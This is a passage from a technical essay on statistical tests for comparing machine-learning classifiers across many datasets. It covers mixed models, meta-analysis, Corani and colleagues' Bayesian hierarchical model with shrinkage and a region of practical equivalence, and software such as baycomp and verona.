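A mixed model can also make the standard error far too small. Geburek, Mallik and colleagues (2024), in *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking*, proposed mixed models for comparing programs that tune the settings of learning algorithms. Their basic model has an effect for each program and a random effect for each benchmark's difficulty. It has no term for how well a program suits a benchmark, so it assumes that the difference between two programs is the same on every benchmark (σ_0 = 0).

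If that assumption is wrong, the model treats repeated runs on the same benchmarks as independent evidence about new benchmarks. Suppose the true differences have a standard deviation of one point across 30 benchmarks, and each benchmark has 100 independent measurements with a standard deviation of three points. The correct standard error of the mean difference is 0.19 points, but the basic model would give about 0.06. McNabb and Murayama quote a warning that leaving out such a term can produce "catastrophically high Type I error rates".

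Geburek and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with more than 30 benchmarks and 50 repetitions. A simple model led to the same conclusion as a Friedman test. A more detailed analysis showed that misleading advice from a simulated expert was not as bad as the experimenters had intended on two benchmarks, a problem hidden by the overall average. Geburek and colleagues recommend mixed models as a supplement to existing methods, but warn that inexperienced users can easily misuse them and find false differences. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) followed the proposal in a comparison on only eight benchmarks.

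### What these tests depend on

The v_i are estimates, so errors in them become errors in the weights. A dataset whose measurements happen to agree unusually well gets too much weight. In the extreme case, two classifiers make the same number of mistakes as each other in every fold of a small dataset. The estimated v_i is then zero, so the initial weight 1/v_i is infinite and the DerSimonian–Laird formula can't be used.

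Q also depends on the assumed fold correlation. If the standard errors in the four-dataset example came from ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation, ignoring the correlation would raise Q from 2.6 to 31, and the researcher would conclude that the true differences vary. An ordinary mixed model has the same problem, because it includes the error shared by all measurements on a dataset in its estimate of the real variation between datasets. This inflates σ_0 but does not invalidate the model's test of δ_0, which depends only on the total variance.

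Both methods treat the datasets as a random sample. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) objects that DerSimonian and Laird never explained what their "population of potential studies" was, or why the studies at hand should be a random sample from it. The same objection applies to the two-step test.

Mixed models can also fail to fit, usually because the best estimate of a variance is zero, as it was for σ_0² with four datasets. Most of the estimation problems that McNabb and Murayama encountered were of this kind. When differences between people made up a tenth of the total variance, such failures still occurred with 82 people and five measurements each. When those differences made up half, the failures affected fewer than 0.7% of models, even in small samples.

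Many researchers respond by removing the term with zero variance and fitting the model again. If the variation is real, the simpler model underestimates the standard error and rejects too many true null hypotheses. Discarding the failed fits doesn't solve the problem either, because the failures are not random. When McNabb and Murayama excluded them from their simulations, the error rate fell below 5%, and the mixed model had up to six percentage points less power than the t-test on the averages.

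## A Bayesian model with a separate variance for each dataset

A random-effects meta-analysis estimates σ_0 and then usually calculates its weights as if the estimate were exact. In the example with four datasets, the estimate was zero, although the data were compatible with much larger values. A Bayesian analysis instead averages over all possible values of σ_0, weighting each by how plausible it is given the data.

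Corani and colleagues built a model of this kind to compare two classifiers. Demšar, who had recommended the two-step test in 2006, is a co-author. The model uses the individual cross-validation results from every dataset, gives each dataset its own variance and allows for the correlation between folds.

### Prior and posterior

In Bayesian statistics, a probability distribution expresses how uncertain someone is about an unknown quantity. The prior is her distribution before she sees the data, and the posterior is her distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

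posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown quantity. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If the prior is flat, meaning all values start out equally plausible, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood.

Corani and Benavoli worked this out for a single dataset in 2015. With a prior that adds almost no information, the posterior for δ_i is a t distribution centred on x̄_i, with scale √v_i and n − 1 degrees of freedom. For anneal, the centre is −1.94 percentage points and the scale is 0.55. The probability that naive Bayes is the better algorithm on this dataset is about 0.0003, half the two-sided p-value of 0.00065. The arithmetic is the same as in the correlated t-test, but because the model includes a prior, the result is a probability about δ_i, which a p-value is not.

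Combining such probabilities across datasets is harder. *Bayesian Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms on Single and Multiple Datasets* (Lacoste, Laviolette and Marchand, 2012) proposed the Poisson binomial test, which treats each dataset as a biased coin whose bias is the probability that the first algorithm is better on that dataset. The test calculates the probability that the first algorithm wins on more than half of the datasets. With three datasets and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, this probability is 0.79.

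Lacoste and colleagues assumed a single test set per dataset, so Corani and Benavoli replaced their probabilities with ones from the correlated t-test. In simulations with 50 datasets, the new version was generally more powerful than the signed-rank test after ten runs of cross-validation, but less powerful after one. Its conclusions cover only the datasets tested, and it counts a tiny advantage the same as a large one if both are equally certain. Corani and Benavoli suggested using a hierarchical model to draw conclusions about the wider population of datasets.

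### The model level by level

The lowest level describes the n differences measured on one dataset. It adds a multivariate normal distribution to the description behind the formula for v_i:

(x_i1, …, x_in) ~ normal, mean δ_i, variance σ_i², covariance ρσ_i²

The model again uses ρ = 1/k. Each dataset has its own σ_i, so the model can assign more uncertainty to an average from a small dataset with erratic results than to one from a large dataset with steady results.

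With ρ fixed, the fold results affect the posterior only through their mean x̄_i and their spread s_i. A researcher could therefore fit the model from a published table that gives the mean and spread of the paired differences for each dataset. The spreads of the two separate accuracies would not be enough, because they don't measure how strongly the accuracies correlate across folds.

Corani and colleagues justify the normal distribution with the central limit theorem, since each accuracy is an average over the examples in a test fold. That argument is weak for a dataset like zoo, where a fold has about ten examples and the two classifiers often tie. Non-normality matters less for the mean of 100 folds than for a single fold, but the model relies most on its assumptions when a dataset is small.

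The next level describes how the true differences vary between datasets:

δ_i ~ Student(δ_0, σ_0, ν)

A Student distribution is a t distribution with an adjustable centre and scale. The degrees of freedom ν control how heavy its tails are. The distribution is practically normal when ν is above about 30, while a small ν makes extreme values much more common. A value more than 4.5 scale units from the centre has a probability of about 1 in 150,000 under a normal distribution and 1 in 90 under a Student distribution with ν = 4.

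The comparison of naive Bayes with aode shows why this is useful. The 54 average differences have a mean of −1.9 points and a standard deviation of 3.3, which would fall to 2.6 without the one dataset where naive Bayes is 16.9 points behind. A normal distribution would have to widen to fit that dataset, making the other 53 look more varied than they are. A Student distribution can treat it as a rare extreme. With ν = 4, a precisely measured dataset six scale units from the centre has a tenth as much influence on δ_0 as one at the centre.

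The heavy tails also change the meaning of σ_0. It is a scale parameter, and the standard deviation of the true differences is larger by a factor of √(ν/(ν − 2)), which is 1.29 for ν = 5 and 1.04 for ν = 30. If ν is 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite.

### The priors

The remaining quantities need priors. Corani and colleagues chose these:

| Quantity | Prior |
|---|---|
| δ_0 | uniform from −1 to 1 |
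| σ_0 | uniform from 0 to 1,000 times the standard deviation of the dataset averages |
| each σ_i | uniform from 0 to 1,000 times the mean within-dataset spread |
| ν | gamma distribution with parameters α and β |
| α | uniform from 0.5 to 5 |
| β | uniform from 0.05 to 0.15 |

The range for δ_0 covers every possible difference between two accuracies or two AUCs when these are expressed as proportions. In percentage points, it would run from −100 to 100.

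The uniform priors for the standard deviations follow *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006), which compared several priors meant to add no information. A flat prior on the logarithm of σ_0, which seems natural for a positive quantity, puts infinite weight near zero. Because data from a hierarchical model can never rule out σ_0 = 0, the resulting posterior is not a valid distribution. An inverse-gamma prior with tiny parameters, common in software at the time, gave answers that depended strongly on how small those parameters were. A flat prior on σ_0 itself avoids both problems if there are at least three groups.

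The upper limits hardly matter, since the posteriors for the standard deviations did not change when Corani and colleagues reduced the factor from 1,000 to 100. With 100 measurements, the prior for σ_i also matters little, because the measurements determine the spread to within about 7% if they are normal. With five measurements, the error would be about 35%. The model does not stabilise such estimates, because it pools information across datasets about the true differences but not about the variances.

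The prior for ν was harder to choose. It is a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has mean α/β. Corani and colleagues found two proposals in the literature, with means of 29 and 20, and saw no strong reason to prefer either. They therefore gave α and β their own distributions, which lets the prior mean of ν range from about 3 to 100.

### Fitting the model

For 54 datasets, the model has 113 unknown quantities: a δ_i and a σ_i for each dataset, plus δ_0, σ_0, ν, α and β. No simple formula gives their joint posterior, so Corani and colleagues use Stan, a programming language for Bayesian inference. Stan draws thousands of sets of values for all 113 quantities, and sets with a higher posterior probability turn up more often. If δ_0 is negative in 97% of the draws, for example, the probability that it is negative is about 0.97. The values of δ_0, σ_0 and ν in each draw can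 also be used to calculate a forecast for the next dataset.

Fitting the model to 5,000 results from 50 datasets took about three minutes on an ordinary laptop. Corani and colleagues made this roughly ten times faster by calculating the likelihood for all the datasets at once. Three minutes is very little compared with the time needed to train 10,000 classifiers, but the time adds up for someone who needs hundreds of comparisons, for instance to choose which attributes to use. Benavoli and colleagues recommend the Bayesian signed-rank test for that purpose, because it takes less than a second, though it uses only the dataset averages.

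### Shrinkage

The model estimates all the true differences together, so the results on one dataset affect the estimates for the others. The calculation is easiest to follow with a normal distribution at the upper level and with δ_0, σ_0 and v_i known. The logarithm of the posterior density of δ_i is then a constant plus

−(δ_i − δ_0)² / (2σ_0²) − (x̄_i − δ_i)² / (2v_i)

The first term penalises values far from the overall mean, and the second penalises values far from the dataset's own average. Setting the derivative with respect to δ_i to zero gives

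(δ_0 − δ_i) / σ_0² + (x̄_i − δ_i) / v_i = 0

and the solution is

estimate of δ_i = w x̄_i + (1 − w) δ_0, where w = σ_0² / (σ_0² + v_i)

If the dataset average is precise, v_i is small, w is close to 1, and the estimate stays near that average. If v_i is large, the estimate moves most of the way to the overall mean, an effect called shrinkage.

The table applies the formula to four of the 54 datasets, with δ_0 set to −1.9 points and σ_0 to 3 points. The standard errors come from the published averages and p-values, and all figures except w are in percentage points. Positive numbers favour naive Bayes. The full model would give somewhat different estimates because it uses a Student distribution.

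| Dataset | Average | Standard error | w | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hepatitis | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.2 |
| grub-damage | +4.4 | 2.5 | 0.58 | +1.7 |
| contact-lenses | +2.0 | 4.3 | 0.33 | −0.6 |
| squash-unstored | −5.6 | 5.4 | 0.23 | −2.8 |

The estimate for contact-lenses changes sign. Naive Bayes did better there by two points, but the standard error is more than twice that, and aode was ahead on most of the other datasets.

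Shrinkage introduces a bias on each individual dataset, but it lowers the average squared error. With x̄_i = δ_i + e_i, the error of the shrunken estimate is

w e_i − (1 − w)(δ_i − δ_0)

The two parts are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error is

w² v_i + (1 − w)² σ_0² = w v_i

The plain average has a mean squared error of v_i. Since w is below 1, the shrunken estimate is more accurate on average over datasets, and the gain is larger for noisier datasets. The calculation uses only the mean and variance of the true differences, so it holds even if they are not normally distributed.

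### Pooling and separate variances

Corani and colleagues prove this result for correlated measurements, but they assume that all datasets have the same known variance. The weight w is then the same for every dataset, and every average moves the same fraction of the way to the overall mean. Their proof therefore supports pooling information across datasets but does not by itself justify giving each dataset its own variance.

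A small calculation can separate the two. In the earlier example, five datasets had a standard error of 0.5 points, the other five had a standard error of 4 points, and σ_0 was 1 point. The table compares the mean squared errors, in squared percentage points, when δ_0, σ_0 and the sampling variances are known. The middle row uses the best single value of w for all ten datasets.

| Estimate of δ_i | Precise datasets | Noisy datasets | All ten |
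|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset average | 0.25 | 16.00 | 8.13 |
| Same shrinkage for every dataset | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Separate shrinkage for each dataset | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.57 |

Pooling accounts for most of the overall improvement. But shrinking every dataset's estimate equally, regardless of how noisy its measurements are, makes the estimates for the precise datasets three times worse than their plain averages. Giving each dataset its own variance prevents this and lowers the total error by another third.

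Corani and colleagues also tested shrinkage in a simulation. They drew true differences in accuracy from a distribution with two peaks, at 0.5 and 2 percentage points, which neither a normal nor a Student distribution can match. For each true difference, they generated a dataset and built two simple classifiers, one with an accuracy of 90% and the other more accurate by that difference. They then performed ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation, fitted the model, and compared its estimates with the true differences. They repeated the experiment 500 times for each number of datasets.

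The table gives the mean squared errors, with accuracies as proportions. The last column shows the expected error of a cruder method that uses the mean of all the averages as the estimate for every dataset. This column is not in their paper but follows from their settings.

| Datasets | Dataset averages | Hierarchical model | Overall mean for every dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00036 | 0.00017 | 0.00012 |
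| 10 | 0.00036 | 0.00014 | 0.00009 |
| 50 | 0.00036 | 0.00012 | 0.00006 |

An error of 0.00036 corresponds to a typical miss of 1.9 points, even after 100 measurements. The hierarchical model reduces this to 1.3 points with five datasets and 1.1 with 50. More datasets help because they make the estimates of δ_0 and σ_0 more precise, whereas each plain average uses only its own dataset.

The last column shows that ignoring the differences between datasets altogether would have worked better still, because the true differences had a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points, much less than the measurement error. The hierarchical model has to estimate from noisy data how similar the datasets are, and it evidently shrank the differences too little. This setting is very favourable to pooling. It also provides little evidence about separate variances, because all the classifiers had accuracies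 close to 90%, which makes the noise per example nearly the same on every dataset.

In a more demanding experiment later in the same paper, Corani and colleagues generated data from three mathematical functions with different amounts of noise, with and without irrelevant attributes, and with 30, 100 or 1,000 examples, which gave 54 settings. They compared a linear classifier with a decision tree on 36 of these settings at a time. Shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by about 60% on average, although the sentence that reports this has the two methods the wrong way round. The sampling variances must have differed greatly in this experiment, so it is better evidence for the whole model. But Corani and colleagues did not fit a version with one variance for all datasets, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from separate variances.

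### Few datasets

The model estimates σ_0 from the variation between datasets, and a handful of datasets contain little information about it. Gelman warns that with four or five groups (here, datasets), a flat prior tends to make the estimate of σ_0 too large and the shrinkage too weak. With one or two groups and no upper limit on σ_0, a flat prior does not give a valid posterior distribution. For small numbers of groups, he suggests a prior that gently favours smaller values, such as a half-Cauchy distribution, which is highest at zero and declines slowly.

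The earlier example, in which three precise averages favoured the first algorithm and a very noisy one the second, shows how much this choice can matter. Treating the standard errors as known and using a normal distribution for the true differences, one can calculate the probability that δ_0 is positive, meaning that the first algorithm is better on average across the population:

| Treatment of σ_0 | Probability that δ_0 is positive |
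|---|---|
| Fixed at zero, its estimate in the meta-analysis | more than 0.999999 |
| Half-Cauchy prior with a scale of one point | 0.99 |
| Flat prior | 0.93 |

Under the flat prior, σ_0 has a median of about half a point, but a 28% chance of exceeding one point and a 9% chance of exceeding three. Averaging over these possibilities removes the overconfidence of the first row. The other two rows differ only because of their priors, and four datasets are too few to tell which prior is more appropriate. With 50 datasets, the choice of prior would usually matter much less.

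### Sensitivity to the prior for ν

Even with 54 datasets, the prior on ν still has some influence, because only the few most extreme datasets carry much information about the tails. Corani and colleagues compared their flexible prior with a fixed gamma distribution with a mean of 20. For most of the six pairs of classifiers they tabulated, switching priors changed the probabilities of the possible outcomes on a new dataset by no more than three percentage points.

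The largest change was in the comparison of hidden naive Bayes with j48, WEKA's version of the C4.5 decision tree. The probability in favour of hidden naive Bayes was 0.87 under the flexible prior and 0.95 under the fixed one. Since the usual threshold is 0.95, the choice of prior could determine whether a difference is declared. A researcher whose result is close to a threshold should report it under more than one prior.

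Corani and colleagues prefer the flexible prior because it fits the data better. They judged the fit by plotting the distribution of the shrunken estimates against that of true differences drawn from each version of the model. This check is reasonable but not ideal, because the shrunken estimates vary less than the true differences do. In the simple normal case, their standard deviation is √w times that of the true differences. If w is 0.8, it is about 11% too small, so the comparison slightly favours models with too little variation.

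### A fixed fold correlation

The model fixes ρ at 1/k, a rule of thumb, so the posterior includes uncertainty about δ_0, σ_0 and every σ_i, but not about ρ. The choice of ρ directly affects the shrinkage. The next table shows the shrinkage of the largest of the ten averages discussed earlier, which have a mean of 1.5 points and a within-dataset spread of 4.3.

| Assumed ρ | Standard error of each average | w | Estimate for the dataset with an average of 4.4 |
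|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| 0.05 | 1.08 | 0.65 | 3.4 |
| 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 0.15 | 1.86 | 0 | 1.5 |

A full Bayesian analysis would soften the last row, because it would not fix σ_0 at zero, but the dependence on ρ would remain.

Corani and Benavoli proved that ρ cannot be estimated from the results on a single dataset. It could in principle be estimated from several datasets that share the same ρ but have different within-dataset spreads. The higher ρ is, the more widely the averages of datasets with large spreads scatter compared with those of datasets with small spreads. Estimating ρ this way would require many datasets, and it would fail if the true differences also varied more on datasets with large spreads. A simpler precaution is to refit the model with ρ at, say, half and twice its usual value and check whether the conclusion changes.

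### Comparable and independent datasets

The model averages the sizes of the differences, so Demšar's objection that accuracies may not be comparable across datasets applies to it as much as to the t-test. The Student distribution limits the influence of extreme datasets, but it does not make accuracies comparable.

Like a precision-weighted mean, the model also assumes that the true differences are unrelated to how noisy their estimates are. If naive Bayes really does relatively well on small datasets, then moving the estimate for contact-lenses from +2.0 to −0.6 is a mistake. A researcher who suspects this could let the expected difference depend on dataset size, so that the estimates for small datasets shrink towards their own mean.

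Finally, the datasets have to be independent. Judging by their names, some of the 54 datasets that Benavoli and colleagues list are related. Three are versions of a problem called monks, three concern solar flares, and two concern squash storage. If the true differences within such a group are similar, the group provides less information than the same number of unrelated datasets.

The effect on this collection is probably small. If the true differences were identical across the three monks datasets, and likewise across the three solar-flare datasets, the standard error of the mean true difference would be about 11% larger than the usual formula gives. With a correlation of 0.5 within each family, it would be 5% larger. But the average differences vary a good deal within each family: −10.0, −4.2 and −0.3 points for monks, and −4.0, −2.8 and −0.7 for solar flares. The problem would be more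 serious in a collection made up largely of variants of a few datasets.

This objection applies equally to the two-step test, which also counts each dataset as separate evidence. With a hierarchical model, unlike a signed-rank test, a researcher can address the objection by adding a level for families between the datasets and the whole population. The published model has no such level.

### Software

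Benavoli and colleagues published R and Python code with their tutorial. A Python library, baycomp, is also available. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists it under Demšar's account and, as of October 2024, dated its latest change to April 2024. The hierarchical test also requires PyStan, which users must install separately, according to Anaconda, a distributor of Python software.

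According to baycomp's *Shortcut functions*, the library's main function for several datasets fits the hierarchical model when given individual fold results, but runs the Bayesian signed-rank test when given one average per dataset. Someone who averages the fold results out of habit therefore gets a test that doesn't use each dataset's variance.

The number of cross-validation runs is another setting to check, because it defaults to one. According to baycomp's *Classes with tests*, the test for a single dataset divides the number of results by the number of runs to find the number of folds. If a researcher enters 100 results from ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation but leaves this setting at one, the test assumes 100 folds and uses a ρ of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which makes the standard error about 2.5 times too small. The hierarchical test has the same setting. Its default prior for ν also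 differs from the published one. The prior mean is between 10 and 200 instead of between 3 and 100, so results near a threshold may not match those from the original code.

A newer Python library, verona, has another version of the model. It lets the user choose ρ, with a default of 0.2, which suits five-fold cross-validation. When a dataset's measured spread is zero, the likelihood grows without limit as σ_i approaches zero, so the library adds a little random noise to half of the results and subtracts the same noise from the other half, which leaves the average unchanged. The size of the noise depends on the region of practical equivalence, so the apparent precision of such a dataset is partly arbitrary.

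The published source code of verona has an error that affects its overall result. The program stores the limits of the region of practical equivalence in a variable, overwrites that variable with the probabilities of equivalence on the individual datasets, and then uses it as if it still held the limits. In the documentation's example, the overall probability of practical equivalence comes out as exactly zero, although it is 50% on one of the four datasets and 94% on another. The probabilities for individual datasets are computed in an earlier step, so the error does not affect them.

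### Applications and a related model

Researchers outside the group that developed the model have also used it. *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success* (2018) applied it to models that predict how students will do, and *Is the Best Better?* (2020) proposed it for comparing language-processing methods.

Zhan and colleagues use a related model with a separate variance for each method instead of each dataset. In their model, the score of a method on one training set is the sum of the method's true score, an effect of that training set on all six methods, and noise whose variance depends on the method. The shared effect accounts for the scores being paired by training set. They avoided a common variance because some methods gave much steadier scores than others, and a common variance would have obscured this difference.

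They fitted the model separately for each dataset and training set size, so they did not estimate δ_0 or σ_0. The results still show how much a comparison can depend on the dataset. One comparison was between Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network and averages the predictions, and deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. On synthetic data, the probability that dropout was better rose from 0.014 with 30 training examples to 1.000 with 50, and stayed high. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, it was 1.000 with 50 examples but 0.019 with 200. On data about the strength of concrete, it was 0.450 with 200 examples and still below 0.95 with 500.

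These probabilities are probably too close to zero or one at the larger sizes. The training sets overlap, so the results share some error, and the model has no counterpart to ρ to account for it.

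## Verdicts of the hierarchical model and the two-step test compared

The signed-rank test tests whether two algorithms differ at all, while Corani and colleagues' hierarchical model estimates whether the difference on a new dataset is likely to be large enough to matter. The two procedures can therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to averaging, and a comparison of their verdicts has to separate these reasons from the effect of each dataset's variance.

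### The region of practical equivalence

Corani and colleagues treat two classifiers as practically equivalent if their true accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. Following the psychologist John Kruschke, they call the range from −1 to +1 point the region of practical equivalence. The posterior for the true difference then gives the probability that the first classifier is practically better, equivalent, or worse. On the dataset squash-unstored, for example, aode is practically better than naive Bayes with probability 0.788, practically equivalent with probability 0.086, and practically worse with probability 0.126.

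The statistician David Hand gave the reason for ignoring small differences. Once a classifier is in use, the data may change over time, or the training sample may turn out to have been biased. Either problem can easily outweigh a small advantage measured in an experiment.

The region of practical equivalence addresses a common complaint about p-values, that a significant difference may be trivial. On the hepatitis dataset, the difference between naive Bayes and AODE is significant, but nearly all of the posterior lies inside the region, so Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the two classifiers are equivalent.

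The other complaint is that a non-significant result does not show that two algorithms perform equally well. Audiology and breast-cancer have similar p-values, 0.622 and 0.598. But the published averages and p-values imply that the true difference lies inside the region of practical equivalence with a probability of about 0.91 for audiology and 0.68 for breast-cancer, where the measurements are noisier. Neither probability is high enough for a firm verdict, though the one for audiology is much closer.

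Readers often assume that a significant difference is a large one. Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues (2019), in *Not All Claims are Created Equal*, surveyed researchers in natural language processing and received 55 replies. When an abstract claims that one system "significantly improves" on another, 82% of respondents expect a hypothesis test and 57% a notable improvement. Although 86% were at least fairly confident that they could interpret a p-value, only a small percentage correctly answered a basic question about one.

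Benavoli and colleagues also complain that the significance level is arbitrary and that a p-value depends on how many observations the researcher intended to collect. Using the region still involves arbitrary choices, because someone has to choose its width and the probability at which to declare a verdict. Benavoli and colleagues show how losses can justify the usual threshold of 0.95. If a wrong verdict has a loss of 20 units and no verdict has a loss of one, then a verdict that is correct with probability p has an expected loss of 20(1 − p), which is less than one if p is above 0.95. A different ratio of losses would give a different threshold.

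The effect of the region on its own is easiest to see on single datasets. The Bayesian version of the correlated t-test has the same arithmetic as the ordinary version, and neither uses information from other datasets. Benavoli and colleagues applied both to ten pairs of classifiers on 54 datasets, which gives 540 comparisons:

| Correlated t-test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No verdict |
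|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

Adding the region removed 57 of the 199 claims of a difference and produced 80 findings of equivalence. Most of the non-significant comparisons remained undecided, so adding the region does not make weak data conclusive.

### From posterior draws to a verdict

When there are many datasets, Corani and colleagues forecast the accuracy difference on the next one. Each draw from the posterior contains values of δ_0, σ_0 and ν, which together define a distribution of true differences. For each of 4,000 draws, they calculate how much of this distribution lies below, inside and above the region, and note which of the three outcomes is most probable. They then report the share of draws in which each outcome is most probable. If one outcome's share exceeds 95%, they declare it the verdict.

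Corani and colleagues illustrate the rule with three draws:

| | Below −1 point | Between −1 and +1 | Above +1 point | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | equivalence |
| Second draw | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.28 | equivalence |
| Third draw | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | below −1 |
| Average probability | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 | |
| Share of draws | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 | |

Equivalence is the most likely of the three outcomes in two of the three draws, so the rule gives 0.67 as the probability that equivalence is the most likely outcome. The average probability of equivalence across the draws is only 0.52, and this is the probability that the difference on the next dataset will lie inside the equivalence region.

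More data widen this gap. Suppose one algorithm is practically better on 65% of all datasets. As the posterior narrows, the average probability that it is practically better on a new dataset approaches 0.65, while the share of posterior draws in which this is the most probable outcome approaches 1.00. A reported probability of 1.00 therefore does not mean that the algorithm will be better on every new dataset, or even on nearly all of them.

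These figures are easy to misread. *Is the Best Better?* used the same rule to compare six programs that label each word in a text with its part of speech. The counts against the simplest program, TnT, ranged from 0.83 to 0.89, and the paper concluded that the other programs would outperform it "80-90% of the time". That would be a correct reading of the average probabilities, but not of the counts. Anyone choosing an algorithm for one new problem needs the averages. The cost argument for the 0.95 threshold also applies to the averages if the cost depends on the result on that problem.

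The rule also defines equivalence by the differences on individual datasets. Suppose that δ_0 is exactly zero and the true differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three points. Then 26% of them lie inside the region and 37% lie on each side. The two algorithms are equally good on average, but the rule would not declare them equivalent. This seems sensible, because the choice between them matters on about three datasets out of four. Equivalence would be the most probable outcome here only if σ_0 were below about 2.3 points.

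### Simulations with known differences

Corani and colleagues compared their model with the signed-rank test on simulated data. They followed the same procedure as in the shrinkage simulation, but drew the true differences from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. They ran both methods 500 times for each of five numbers of datasets, from 10 to 50.

In the first experiment, the distribution was centred on zero, and about 80% of the true differences lay inside the region. In the second, the centre was half a percentage point, which is a real difference but too small to matter by the chosen standard. With 50 datasets, the results were:

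| Centre of the true differences | Signed-rank test rejects the null hypothesis | Model declares equivalence | Model declares a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 5% | about 70% | never |
| 0.5 points | about 25% | about 40% | never |

The null hypothesis is false, so the 25% of rejections in the second row are correct, and the signed-rank test rejects more often as the number of datasets grows. Corani and colleagues acknowledge that the test gives a correct answer about a difference of exactly zero, but object that few people care about that answer. In the remaining 75% of cases, the researcher learns nothing definite from the test, whereas the model's probability of equivalence keeps rising as datasets are added.

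Corani and colleagues emphasise that their model made no Type I errors in these two experiments. However, equivalence was by far the most probable outcome in both, with 80% and 74% of the true differences inside the equivalence region. False claims of a difference would be most common when equivalence is only slightly more probable than a difference, which neither experiment covers. The first row was, by contrast, the hardest case for the signed-rank test, because its null hypothesis was exactly true there.

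A larger null hypothesis is harder to reject, so the model should have less power when the algorithms really differ. Corani and colleagues tested this with 50 datasets and centres between 1.5 and 3 points. The signed-rank test was more powerful when the centre was just outside the region, and the two methods had similar power when the centre was above two points.

None of these simulations reveals much about unequal variances, because the datasets were again about equally noisy.

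The experiment with three mathematical functions is more informative, because its datasets varied widely in size and noise. The true differences favoured the linear classifier over the decision tree by two points on average, and by more than one point in 65% of the settings. Corani and colleagues analysed 200 random selections of 36 settings. The difference was significant under the signed-rank test in 28% of them, and the linear classifier was practically better under the hierarchical model in 27.5%.

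Equal power is a good result for the model, since it had to establish a larger difference. Using the variances may have made up for this, but so may a looser threshold. The model declares a difference when one side has a probability above 0.95. Without a region, this would roughly correspond to a two-sided p-value below 0.10, while the signed-rank test had to reach 0.05. The experiment does not show how much each factor contributed.

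Corani and colleagues add that the model remains informative below the threshold. They looked at posterior odds, the probability of one outcome divided by that of another. In 11% of the simulations, the linear classifier's odds against both alternatives were above 20, although its probability did not exceed 0.95. In a further 33%, both odds were above 3. The odds wrongly favoured equivalence by this standard in 2% and never favoured the decision tree.

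However, these extra findings come partly from a less strict criterion. Both odds can be above 3 when the probability is only slightly over 0.60, and a signed-rank test with a looser significance level would also detect more differences. One advantage of the model is that a probability of 0.70 can be interpreted without a threshold, while a p-value of 0.30 gives little information about which algorithm is better.

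### Five classifiers on 54 datasets

On real data nobody knows the true differences in accuracy, so a comparison can show only where the methods disagree. Benavoli and colleagues applied three methods to five classifiers: naive Bayes, aode, hidden naive Bayes, the decision tree algorithm j48, and j48gr, a version of j48 that grafts branches onto the finished tree.

The Bayesian signed-rank test uses only the 54 averages, but it uses the same region as the hierarchical model. In each of 150,000 draws, it gives the averages random weights that add up to one, then checks, for every pair of datasets, whether the mean of their two averages lies below, inside or above the region. The outcome with the largest total weight wins the draw, and the result is how often each outcome won.

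The two papers, written by overlapping teams, label the outcomes in opposite directions. Corani and colleagues also write in one sentence that j48 is favoured over hidden naive Bayes, but their table shows the reverse. The table below therefore names the favoured classifier, and it omits probabilities below 0.05.

| Pair | Signed-rank p-value | Bayesian signed-rank test | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
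| naive Bayes, aode | 0.000001 | aode 0.90, equivalent 0.10 | aode 0.72, equivalent 0.28 |
| naive Bayes, hidden naive Bayes | 0.001 | hidden naive Bayes 1.00 | hidden naive Bayes 1.00 |
| naive Bayes, j48 | 0.463 | j48 0.77, naive Bayes 0.23 | j48 0.79, naive Bayes 0.20 |
| naive Bayes, j48gr | 0.394 | j48gr 0.82, naive Bayes 0.18 | j48gr 0.84, naive Bayes 0.15 |
| aode, hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | equivalent 0.96 | equivalent 1.00 |
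| aode, j48 | 0.077 | aode 0.91, j48 0.06 | equivalent 0.51, aode 0.46 |
| aode, j48gr | 0.106 | aode 0.89, j48gr 0.07 | equivalent 0.56, aode 0.41 |
| hidden naive Bayes, j48 | 0.067 | hidden naive Bayes 0.97 | hidden naive Bayes 0.91, equivalent 0.07 |
| hidden naive Bayes, j48gr | 0.084 | hidden naive Bayes 0.96 | hidden naive Bayes 0.92, equivalent 0.05 |
| j48, j48gr | below 0.001 | equivalent 1.00 | equivalent 1.00 |

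At the usual thresholds, hidden naive Bayes beats naive Bayes under both the ordinary signed-rank test and the hierarchical model, and six other pairs are undecided under both. The two methods give different results for the remaining three pairs.

The sharpest disagreement is over j48 and j48gr. The signed-rank test finds a highly significant advantage for j48gr, while the hierarchical model gives a probability of 1 that the two are practically equivalent. Both conclusions are right, because the grafted version did better on most datasets, but nearly always by a tiny amount. Corani and colleagues got the same result when they narrowed the region of practical equivalence to half a percentage point either way. A user for whom the extra branches have no drawback may still prefer j48gr for its small gain on most datasets.

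The variances don't explain this disagreement, because the Bayesian signed-rank test ignores them and also gives equivalence a probability of 1.00. The same is true for aode and hidden naive Bayes, where the verdict is equivalence under both Bayesian methods but the ordinary test is inconclusive.

For naive Bayes and aode, Benavoli and colleagues ran the Bayesian signed-rank test with and without the region. Without it, the probability that aode is better was practically 1, in line with the tiny p-value. Adding the region lowered the probability to 0.90, which is below the threshold. The hierarchical model lowers it further, to 0.72.

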